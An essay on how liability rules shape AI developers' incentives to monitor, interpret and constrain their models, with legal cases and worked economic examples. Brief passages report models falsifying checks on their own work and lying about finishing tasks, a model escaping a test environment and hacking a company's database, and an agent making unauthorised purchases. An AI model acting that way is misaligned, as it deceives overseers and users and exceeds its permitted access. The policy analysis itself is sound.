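# How Liability Rules Affect AI Developers' Incentives to Oversee Their Systems

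## Five liability designs and three kinds of oversight

Liability law decides who bears the cost when one party's activity harms another. When artificial intelligence (AI) causes the harm, the cost can fall on the developer (the company that trains a model and decides how to release it) or the deployer (the business or person that uses the model), or it can stay with the victim. A party that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Developers prevent harm through oversight, which means monitoring their systems, finding out why those systems behave as they do, and limiting what they can do. Lawyers and economists disagree about which liability rule gives developers the most reason to do this work, and some argue that liability can discourage parts of it.

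*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) gives two small examples, one involving a deployer and the other a developer. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. He sued, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline, the deployer, responsible. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental AI agent Operator (an AI agent carries out tasks for a user with little supervision) spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had built a safeguard that should have made Operator ask before buying anything, so the failure was in the developer's work.

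### What a plaintiff must prove

A victim who wants compensation usually has to bring a tort claim. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes torts as harmful civil wrongs, as opposed to crimes, for which the victim can sue for damages. The most general tort is negligence, or carelessness that harms someone. The person who sues, the plaintiff, has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

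Duty means that the law required the defendant to take care not to harm the plaintiff in this way. In the United States everyone, including AI developers, owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). The duty is much narrower when the victim has suffered only emotional distress or financial loss.

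Breach means the defendant fell short of reasonable care. To decide this, courts look at earlier decisions, expert opinion and industry practice. A developer that skips a safety practice its competitors follow gives the plaintiff strong evidence of breach.

Causation is harder than it sounds, because it is not enough that the developer was careless and that its model did harm. The carelessness has to have caused the harm. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model later gives a user dangerous advice. The user has to show that the tests would have made a difference, for instance because the developer would have held the model back or added a safeguard. The harm must usually have been foreseeable as well. In England the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a non-binding statement of the law in July 2026. It concluded that developers of general-purpose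 models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

Finally, damage is a loss that the law recognises. If the plaintiff proves all four elements, the court orders the defendant to compensate her. It can add punitive damages, which are payments above her loss, if the defendant's conduct was outrageous or reckless.

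### One fraud under five designs

A case from Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how the designs differ. A user tells an AI agent to buy party supplies online. While browsing, the agent defrauds a stranger. Suppose she loses $50,000 and neither the user nor the developer intended the fraud.

Under fault-based liability, or negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the loss. The stranger might show, for example, that the developer never tested whether its agent was prone to deceive people. If the developer tested properly and added sensible safeguards, the stranger bears the loss herself.

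As American law stands, the stranger could lose even against a careless developer, because the fraud cost her only money. The classic authority is *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case in which a lender lost money by relying on a carelessly prepared audit report. The court refused to make the accountants pay because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with them. Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gap a "remedial black hole". He wants courts to close it by recognising a new duty on developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. He finds some support in a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let the victims of a fraud sue the bank that had employed the fraudster, since the bank knew or should have known of the risk. Under such a duty, the stranger's case would depend on how good the developer's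 precautions were.

Under strict developer liability, the developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was, and the stranger has to prove only that the agent caused her loss. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* notes that the law already treats keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite this way, and argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI similarly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have been slow to add to the list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, so this design would probably need legislation. The legislation would have to cover purely financial loss for the stranger to recover. It would also have to limit which harms the developer is liable for. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a beginner to code so well that he goes on to break into a crypto wallet, and a completely general strict rule would make the developer pay for that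 theft.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for wrongs committed by another that acts for it, as an employer pays for an employee. Here the agent was shopping for the user, so the user is the obvious candidate, though some scholars would hold the developer liable as well. The employer is liable however careful it was, but only if the employee committed a tort within the scope of the job. If the agent lied to a seller to get paper plates, the lie was within that scope. If it joined an unrelated conversation and cheated someone there, then on ordinary principles it was acting outside that scope, and the victim gets no compensation from anyone. The developer is also not liable if the user had downloaded the model and was running it on his own computer, because the model was then no longer acting on the developer's behalf.

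All this assumes that a court will treat software like an employee who can commit a tort, which English courts are not expected to do. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce's statement starts from the position that AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for it.

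Entity liability makes only a separate legal entity liable for the harm. The entity might be the AI system itself, if a legislature made it a legal person, or an ordinary company that the developer sets up to hold the system. Alicia Lai proposed a version of the first kind, modelled on the corporation, in a 2021 article cited in *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025). The stranger sues the entity. If it owns $20,000 and carries no insurance, she recovers at most $20,000 of her $50,000, and she cannot pursue the developer for the rest merely because it built the agent. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a defendant with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Entity liability is unrelated to "entity-based regulation", which means rules that apply to AI companies as organisations instead of to particular models.

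The last design is a compensation fund, a pool financed by levies or taxes that pays victims without a lawsuit against whoever caused the harm. Haykel calls it the "net", because its purpose is quick relief without an argument about fault. The stranger would file a claim and show that an AI agent had defrauded her, but the fund would pay only if it covers fraud. In 2019 Jin Yoshikawa proposed a no-fault insurance scheme for personal injuries involving AI, and a fund with that limit would not pay her. The developer pays only through its contributions. These can be the same whatever its record, or they can vary with its own record or measured risk, which insurers call experience rating.

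Legislators can combine the designs. They can also attach a safe harbour to any of the first four. A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it takes specified steps, such as getting an outside audit.

### Product liability is a mixture

Many proposals for AI would use product liability, the body of law that covers defective goods. Product liability is only partly strict, although commentators often describe it as strict. It is strict for manufacturing defects. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law strongly influence American judges, defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design. If a bottle leaves the factory cracked and bursts in a customer's hand, the maker pays however good its inspections were.

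A design defect affects every unit of a product. In most US states, the plaintiff must show that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative, which is close to showing that the maker was careless. Courts in some states instead apply a stricter test, whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. Ramakrishnan observes that even this test tends to impose liability in cases where the accident is itself good evidence of negligence.

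The distinction fits AI badly. Every copy of a model is the same, so a tendency to defraud strangers would be present in all of them, which points to a design defect and a negligence-like test. Herbosch argues, however, that courts should class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, to which the strict rule would apply. Courts also have not settled whether software counts as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts had mostly not treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical object, but in 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product.

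Product liability also applies only to things that someone sells or distributes, so it doesn't cover harm from a system that the developer is still testing in-house. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. The general duty of care in negligence does cover harm from systems in testing.

### Monitoring, interpreting and constraining

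Developer oversight covers three activities that a liability rule can affect separately.

Monitoring is testing a system before release and watching, logging and reviewing its behaviour afterwards. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, which crossed a threshold in the company's biological-risk evaluations.

Interpreting is finding out why a system behaves as it does. A modern model consists of an enormous array of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so its developer cannot read the reason for a given action directly from them. Some researchers study the numbers themselves, while others trace behaviour back to its causes in training. Ramakrishnan quotes an example of the second approach from May 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published what developers had told it about their models' misbehaviour.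 Models had falsified checks on their own work and lied to users about finishing tasks. METR inferred that training had caused this, because automated graders can reward a model for exploiting flaws in the grading.

Constraining a system means limiting what it can do, through training, safeguards, restricted access, delayed release or shutdown. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic held back the public release of its Mythos model because the model was skilled at hacking.

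The same rule can affect these activities differently because some omissions are much easier to prove than others. Suppose the stranger sues for negligence. If the agent could deal with third parties without asking the user to confirm, she can point to the missing confirmation step, and perhaps to a competitor's agent that has one, and easily connect the omission to her loss. If her complaint is that the developer never studied why its models deceive people, she has to prove what research that was never done would have found, that it would have found it in time, and that the developer would have acted on it.

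Gabriel Weil has made a similar point about missing tests and treats it as a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. This helps a plaintiff who can show that a reasonable developer would have run a particular test, but it helps less with open-ended research, where there is no settled practice to measure the developer against. Ramakrishnan also argues that courts can judge a developer by its policies, release decisions and accident rates without examining how the model works internally. If he is right, a developer could successfully defend against many negligence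 claims without knowing why its model misbehaved.

Secrecy widens the difference, because users may notice the traces a safeguard leaves, while testing and research happen inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many AI labs reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability properly after an accident. Monitoring and interpreting a system also produce records, which a developer can use to show that it was diligent and a plaintiff can use to show that the developer knew of the danger. A developer that skips this work avoids creating records that could be used against it, but it gets no such protection from leaving out a safeguard.

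### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of evidence help show how the designs affect oversight, but none is sufficient alone. Economic models predict what a self-interested company would do under each rule. They can isolate one cause at a time, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions, starting with the one that companies calculate their self-interest at all. Ramakrishnan thinks this assumption is most reasonable for sophisticated commercial firms, and the leading AI developers are such firms. Experiments and statistics record what people and companies did when liability changed, and the histories of industries such as nuclear power and vaccines show how whole systems of liability and compensation worked over decades. Both kinds of evidence concern activities that differ from AI development, often in how well anyone understood the risk. The texts of laws and bills show which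 precautions earn a developer legal protection, but not whether developers respond.

AI developers' conduct is the most direct evidence of how liability affects them, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because lawsuits come with bad publicity, worried customers and political pressure. Ramakrishnan says only that exposure to tort liability is "perhaps partly" the reason for the industry's efforts to deal with serious risks, including Anthropic's delayed release.

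Almost all the measured effects come from outside AI because the law has had little time to act on AI developers. Few cases on AI liability had reached the English courts by July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). American courts have begun to hear the first large group of suits over chatbots, and some have already settled. Tort claims normally settle, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that those that go to judgment can take years or even decades. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, and each is subject to the laws of many places at once, so researchers have no similar developers under a different rule to compare them with.

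## Economic models of strict and fault-based liability

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished a company's care level, meaning how carefully it carries out a risky activity, from its activity level, meaning how much of the activity it does, if any. For an AI developer, care includes testing a system and adding safeguards, and activity includes how many systems it releases and to how many people. Shavell showed that strict liability and negligence can lead a self-interested company to take the same care, but that only a strictly liable company considers the harm that remains despite that care when it chooses its activity level.

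### Choosing how careful to be

If a company spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises. An accident does harm h, so the total cost to society is x + p(x)h, the spending on care plus the expected harm. This total is smallest at a level of care x*, beyond which another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

A strictly liable company pays for its care and for all the harm, so its own cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses x*. Suppose courts applying a negligence rule set the standard of reasonable care at x*. A company that meets the standard pays only x*. A company that falls short pays x + p(x)h, which is at least x* + p(x*)h and so more than x*. The company therefore meets the standard but doesn't exceed it, because extra care would cost money without reducing what it owes.

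In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand gave courts a way to find this standard. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. When a court considers a single precaution, P is how much that precaution would have lowered the probability of the harm.

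Consider a developer whose system, without monitoring, has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm to strangers. Monitoring costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 5%. Research into why the system behaves as it does costs another $1 million and cuts the chance further, to 3%. The Hand formula implies that the developer should do both, since monitoring prevents $5 million of expected harm for $2 million and the research prevents another $2 million for $1 million. But suppose no court can observe the research, so the legal standard requires only monitoring.

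| What the developer does | Safety spending | Expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Monitoring | $2m | $5m | $7m | $2m |
| Monitoring and research | $3m | $3m | $6m | $3m |

Under strict liability the developer does both, because that is the cheapest row for it. Under negligence it stops at monitoring. (This assumes that the developer has $100 million to pay. A company that would go bankrupt first has different incentives.)

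The table overstates a careless developer's liability, because negligence law also requires that the carelessness caused the harm. If courts held the developer liable only for accidents that monitoring would have prevented, skipping monitoring would cost $5 million instead of $10 million. The developer would still prefer to spend $2 million on monitoring.

The difference between the rules therefore comes from precautions that courts cannot check. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for any crane accident, so it may buy a safer crane. Under negligence, it may keep the old one because a victim would struggle to prove that it clearly needed replacing.

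Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects that courts would not require a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research, especially research that is not yet well established in practice. A court might therefore find that a developer took reasonable care even if it knew the developer had skipped research into how AI systems work.

Choi also points out that the case for strict liability depends on what developers know. The rule pushes a company to use its knowledge of how to prevent harm, but developers may not know any affordable way to do so. In the example, this means deleting the last row of the table. The developer then takes the same care under both rules, and strict liability affects only the decision whether to release the system.

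### Choosing whether to release

Shavell first illustrated activity levels with driving. Careful drivers still hit pedestrians occasionally, so each extra mile adds some expected harm. A careful driver who is liable only for negligence ignores this harm and may go for a drive on a whim. A strictly liable driver goes only if the trip is worth more to him than the harm he expects to pay for. For businesses, the effect comes through prices, as when strictly liable taxi firms add the cost of accidents to their fares and people take fewer taxis.

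Suppose that releasing the AI system earns the developer $5 million before safety costs. Under negligence, the developer spends $2 million on monitoring, releases the system and keeps $3 million. Under strict liability, its cheapest option costs $6 million, so it doesn't release the system because it would lose $1 million. If the $5 million is everything that anyone gains from the release, not releasing is also better for society, because release with monitoring alone would cost a total of $7 million.

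Negligence gives potential victims more reason to avoid harm than strict liability does. Pedestrians who bear their own losses have a reason to walk less along dangerous roads, but that reason disappears if drivers always pay. Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is therefore better where reducing injurers' activity matters more than reducing victims' activity. The case for it is stronger when the victims are strangers, who can do little to avoid someone else's AI agent, than when the victim is a user who could have checked the system's work.

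American courts seldom apply this reasoning to ordinary dangerous activities, generally reserving strict liability for those that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Blasting qualifies, but driving and hunting do not, and courts may treat even a single company's gas pipelines as common because they run throughout a town. Shavell found no other country with this restriction and thinks it is a mistake. He argues that if strict liability is right for the only person in a community who does something dangerous, it is also right for each person when many do it.

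The restriction could matter a great deal for AI. Ramakrishnan expects that more companies, in the United States and abroad, will be able to build systems with dangerous capabilities. As that happens, plaintiffs will find it harder to persuade a court that developing such systems is uncommon.

### Whether a court can find the release itself careless

Gabriel Weil thinks this difference over activity levels is a decisive weakness of negligence for advanced AI. *The case for AI liability* (Weil 2025) compares a developer to an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he could have driven a smaller car. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether developers used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system given how little anyone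 knew about making it safe. In a July 2026 manuscript, he adds that some failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. He writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in those cases, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a system despite a large remaining risk can just as naturally count as carelessness in releasing AI systems. Courts have also found that some activities are too risky to carry on at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that a club should stop using a ground if matches there put others at substantial risk.

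On this view, judges do not question the driver's choice of trip because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing an AI system that might behave dangerously in ways its developer cannot prevent. He thinks a developer who offered this as a defence would risk punitive damages, and he found no case of a developer trying it. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, for example, OpenAI argued instead that it had tested its model thoroughly and built in safeguards.

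These precedents support Ramakrishnan on extreme cases more than on close ones. The rule in *Lance* covers a drug that nobody should take, whereas a general-purpose AI model usually has many harmless users. The cricket club in *Bolton* won because the risk was very small. The developers' pleadings are also weak evidence, since the plaintiffs in the chatbot cases could identify specific precautions and the developers had no need to argue that none existed.

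A developer can limit a system's first release to trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, rather than release it fully or not at all. A court can compare a limited release with what the defendant did, much as it would compare two safeguards.

In the worked example, a court could find the release negligent only if it discovered that a 5% risk remained after monitoring and decided that this risk outweighed the benefits. A jury could probably do this if the risk were glaring, but it is much less likely to get a close decision right years later. Under strict liability, the developer weighs the risk before release using its own estimates, and no court has to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

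### Benefits that go to other people

The developer's calculation leads to the right decision only if the developer also receives the benefits. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm from their systems when they collect only part of the benefit. Suppose the release in the example also provides $4 million in benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. The total benefit is now $9 million, and releasing the system with both monitoring and research would leave society $3 million better off. A strictly liable developer would still lose $1 million, so it holds the system back. Under negligence, it releases the system with monitoring alone and society gains $2 million, which is a better result than under strict liability even though the developer takes less care.

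Weil's first answer to worries about lost innovation is that if faster AI progress is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm it causes. This argument holds for benefits that customers pay for, but not for the $4 million in the example.

Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidize benefits that go to outsiders. With a $4 million subsidy, the developer in the example would earn $9 million, spend $3 million on safety and expect to pay $3 million for harm. It would release the system and do the research, which is the best outcome considered so far. Weil (2024) takes the same position in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes.

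Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect developers' many small decisions about what a system will do. In one of his examples, a developer decides how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the answers are worth $1 million to users, bring the developer an extra $100,000 and lead to $300,000 of harm. A strictly liable developer would lose $200,000 by allowing them, so it makes the model refuse. A subsidy for releasing the model doesn't change this, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. To change the decision, the government would have to subsidise particular capabilities in particular circumstances. He thinks legislators are unlikely to create such a scheme and officials would struggle to run it.

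On this argument, strict liability can produce too much of one kind of oversight, because it gives developers more reason to constrain their systems even where the constraint does more harm than good. The problem is worst for features that help many people but earn little. Ramakrishnan adds that liability could push developers away from whole markets, such as chatbots for the public, where some users will have mental health problems, and towards selling to businesses. He accepts that negligence has some of the same effect, because courts make mistakes and trials are expensive, but he thinks judges can limit it by dismissing weak categories of claim early.

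Safety research can also benefit others. If one developer finds out why models deceive people, its rivals can use the result. Weil concedes that most developers will probably underinvest in such research even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, and he suggests prizes and other subsidies. The strictly liable developer in the example buys the research only because it saves the developer more money than it costs.

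A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. The dose example would then fall under negligence. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A system that can attack a power grid by itself seems to, but he asks how a court should classify one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He argues that the only sensible way to decide is to consider how much risk each ability adds and how good the reasons for releasing it are, as a negligence court would anyway. He also expects the case for strict liability to weaken as powerful hacking tools spread, because releasing another one might then help defenders more than attackers.

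### Presuming carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule between strict and fault-based liability. A plaintiff in a negligence case ordinarily has to produce evidence of what the developer did wrong. Under his malfunction doctrine, she could instead show that the AI system behaved in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find the developer negligent unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

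The idea extends the principle of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that normally happens only through carelessness. Courts in many states already allow a similar inference when an ordinary product plainly malfunctions. Ramakrishnan suggests two tests for AI. A system malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or if it violates a clear safety expectation that users or others hold. A medical chatbot that invents plainly false information would probably count as malfunctioning under the second test. One that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out wrong would not, so the developer could offer the chatbot without paying for every mistake.

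Part of the purpose is to help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness. AI companies employ many of the world's experts on their systems, and many outside experts used to work for them, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

The doctrine also changes the developer's incentives in the worked example. Suppose the $100 million harm would count as a malfunction, and that juries hold the developer liable in 60% of such cases even though it monitored its system. With monitoring alone, the developer spends $2 million and expects to pay $3 million in damages, which leaves no profit from the $5 million it earns. If it also does the research, it spends $3 million and expects to pay $1.8 million, which leaves a profit of $200,000. It therefore does the research and releases the system, whereas neither pure rule led it to do both without a subsidy.

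The result is sensitive to the 60% rate at which juries hold the developer liable, and nobody knows what that rate would be for AI. The developer would skip the research if the rate were below half, and would not release the system if it were above two-thirds.

Weil would go further in cases like these. He helped design a Rhode Island bill that would hold the developer liable if its system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would be liable even if it proved that it had been careful.

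Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the malfunction doctrine gives plaintiffs less reason to investigate a company's internal decisions, because they have less to prove. Plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness investigate those decisions and publicise what they find, and the harm to the company's reputation may deter it more than the compensation it pays. He thinks most plaintiffs would investigate anyway, since evidence of bad conduct can lead to punitive damages. Plaintiffs in the early suits against OpenAI have already alleged that it rushed a model to market and cut its safety testing short.

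### Contracts instead of torts

Developers and their customers could also decide between themselves who pays for harm. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues for this in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Software companies already disclaim most liability in the terms users accept. Ball expects courts to weaken that protection for AI and proposes replacing it with a system of negotiated contracts.

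AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate the terms for each commercial use of an AI agent, based on its estimated risk. A developer might promise a florist generous cover and offer a hospital much less. The contracts could include payments to third parties, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In return, developers would gain protection from tort claims. Ball says this arrangement would probably not be enough for catastrophic risks.

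In economic theory, customers can give firms enough reason to take precautions without liability, but only if they know how risky each firm is. Shavell considers diners who might get food poisoning. If they know each restaurant's risk, they avoid the dangerous ones or pay less to eat there, so restaurants take the right precautions even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to spend the money.

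A developer's customers are often in the second position, because they can test a system's behaviour but can't easily tell how well its developer understands it. Ball would therefore require developers to publish basic information about training, security and test results, and he hopes that independent evaluators will do more. Without such measures, contracts would give developers little reason to do the research in the worked example, since customers couldn't see it any better than a court could.

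Contracts are harder to use to protect people who are not party to them. Weil, replying to a different critic of AI liability, argues that customers who suffer harm can demand compensation or take their business elsewhere, while third parties have no such leverage. The stranger who lost $50,000 to someone else's AI agent never chose the agent and had no chance to negotiate. Ball's contracts could compensate people like her, but the developer and its customer would both save money by keeping the amount low. A commenter on his essay made the related point that what a bystander would accept in a contract depends on what she could recover without one, so the law still has to decide who pays when there is no agreement.

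### When one company trains the model and another uses it

Developers often sell access to other companies, and the law can then put the cost of harm on the developer, the deployer or both. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this choice for systems that sometimes produce confident falsehoods. In the model, a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, decides whether to take an action that might harm third parties. She can buy an AI system's recommendation and pay to check it, though her check catches only some errors. The developer can invest in improving the system's accuracy, but the professional cannot see how much it has invested.

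If the professional is liable, she has the right incentives to check the output and decide whether to go ahead. But the developer then has no reason to invest in accuracy, because customers who cannot see the investment will not pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the professional may use the system partly to shift the blame and may check it less. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the professional liable is better only when her checking is critical and liability would lead her to do it. Once systems are accurate enough to use without checks, the developer should be liable. A somewhat more accurate system can also make outcomes worse, because it may lead professionals to stop checking while the checks are still worthwhile.

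*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. Tsoy first assumes that only these companies bear the cost of accidents. The developer still invests in safety, because the companies will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because every company benefits from its work and its fees capture only part of the gain.

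Tsoy then adds liability for the developer, which affects investment in safety training in two opposite ways. The training reduces some accident costs, so extra liability for those costs makes it more worthwhile. Other accident costs remain however much the companies invest. Liability for these reduces everyone's profits and shrinks the business, so the companies have less to gain from making it safer.

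In Tsoy's model, companies' investment in safety training depends on the product of two numbers. One is the margin between the highest price any customer would pay and the costs that training cannot remove. The other is the costs that training can reduce. If the margin is 0.5 and the reducible costs are 0.02, the product is 0.010. Suppose new liability adds 0.01 to the reducible costs. If it also lowers the margin by 0.05, the product rises to 0.0135 and companies invest more. If it instead lowers the margin by 0.2, the product falls to 0.009 and they invest less. The model covers frequent, minor failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

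Moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer, by contrast, does not change how much anyone invests in safety. The developer raises its fees to cover what it now expects to pay, and the agencies save the same amount. This result depends on the agencies knowing how much the developer has invested when they negotiate the fee. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, the customer does not know how much the developer has invested, so fees cannot reward the developer for investing, and it invests only if the law makes it liable.

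## Models of how liability affects what developers choose to find out

The developer in the earlier worked example already knew how likely its system was to do harm and how much each precaution would help. Real developers have to find these things out through tests before release, logs afterwards and research into how their models work. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied whether liability gives a company enough reason to obtain such information, and concluded that strict liability does. Later writers found that companies also have a reason to avoid this information, because what they learn about a danger may help someone sue them.

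### Why a company that pays for harm wants to know about it

A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous has to choose a level of care for the average risk, which is too little if the product is dangerous and too much if it is safe. Under strict liability the company pays for both its care and the harm, so better information saves the company as much as it saves society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) report in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that a strictly liable company obtains the right amount of information and then takes the right amount of care.

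Suppose a developer can run a $1 million test before it releases a model. There is a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the test will find the flaw if it is there. An unfixed flaw causes $50 million of harm half the time. A $5 million fix halves that chance to 25%. (Applying the fix without testing would not be worthwhile, because it would cost $5 million and prevent only $2.5 million of expected harm.)

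If the developer releases the model untested, the expected harm is 20% × 50% × $50 million, or $5 million. If it tests, it spends $1 million, and in the 20% of cases where it finds the flaw, it also spends $5 million on the fix and still expects $12.5 million of harm. The expected total is $1 million + 20% × $17.5 million, or $4.5 million. A strictly liable developer pays for every harm, so it runs the test.

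Under negligence, the result depends on how courts apply the rule. Shavell considered versions that base liability on the company's care alone and versions that also take into account its decision to inform itself. In another 1992 paper, Louis Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can lead companies to acquire too much information, because a company that learns what the standard of care requires and meets it is not liable for the harm that remains.

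Suppose courts in the example treat an untested release as careless and testing plus fixing as reasonable care. Not testing still costs the developer $5 million, but testing costs only $2 million ($1 million for the test plus a 20% chance of paying for the fix). If the test cost $2 million, the developer would still run it, even though the information saves society only $1.5 million.

Insurance can reverse these results. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a company that doesn't know whether its activity is safe or dangerous can buy insurance at a premium based on the average risk. If it finds out, its premium falls or rises to match the actual risk. A company that dislikes risk may prefer to keep the average premium and not find out, even if the information is free and would help it choose its precautions. This can happen under both strict liability and negligence.

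### When test results help the plaintiff

In the first calculation, victims could prove that the model caused their harm whether or not the developer had tested it. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that Shavell was wrong to assume plaintiffs have other sources of information. A worker who develops cancer decades after handling a chemical has to produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, and if it does none, the worker probably has no case.

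Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". When she wrote, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and she held liability law partly responsible. Her later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), describes companies that also manipulated the scientific record on their products' hazards.

Suppose that victims in the example can prove causation 20% of the time without test records and 80% of the time with them. An untested release now costs a strictly liable developer 20% of $5 million, or $1 million. If the developer tests, it pays $1 million for the test, and in the 20% of cases with a flaw it also pays $5 million for the fix and expects to pay $10 million in damages. Its expected total is $4 million, so it does not test, even though testing would leave society $500,000 better off.

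Ramakrishnan points out that test records showing a company knew about a danger also expose the company to punitive damages. Even if victims could prove every harm, testing would save the developer only $500,000 compared with not testing. Punitive damages averaging 20% of compensation would cancel this saving if courts awarded them only against developers that knew of the flaw. A developer that paid for a fix could argue that it was not reckless, but it would still have released the model knowing that a 25% chance of harm remained.

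Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* models a seller whose product may do harm that nobody could have known about until some customers suffered it. Under strict liability with ordinary compensation, the seller has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. It also has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or repair a harmful product and make the public less likely to detect the harm.

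The comparison with chemicals fits some AI harms better than others. Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear late and have many possible causes, because victims can more easily prove injuries that follow immediately. A user who acts on a chatbot's bad advice often has a copy of the conversation. Outsiders can also put questions to a model once it is on sale, whereas researchers surveying chemical testing for the US National Research Council could not establish what some products contained.

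Other AI harms are much more like the worker's cancer. Ramakrishnan's examples are a cyberattack that might have happened without the model's help, and the suicide of a child who was mentally ill before talking to a chatbot. In these cases, a developer's own tests might be among the best evidence a plaintiff could find, because they show what the model could do or how it treated vulnerable users.

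He also thinks AI developers may have more reason to avoid testing than other manufacturers do. Regulators can require carmakers and chemical companies to test products or report dangers, and he sees no comparable regime for AI, although some recent laws make developers disclose parts of their safety work. A company may also avoid looking for dangers to protect its reputation, as well as to avoid lawsuits. He doesn't think narrow self-interest explains everything AI companies do, but he sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

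### Which rule makes knowledge more costly

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution at most. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove what the developer knew or should have known, but evidence of knowledge would still support punitive damages and would probably lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both kinds of award, but he thinks this would have a serious drawback, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

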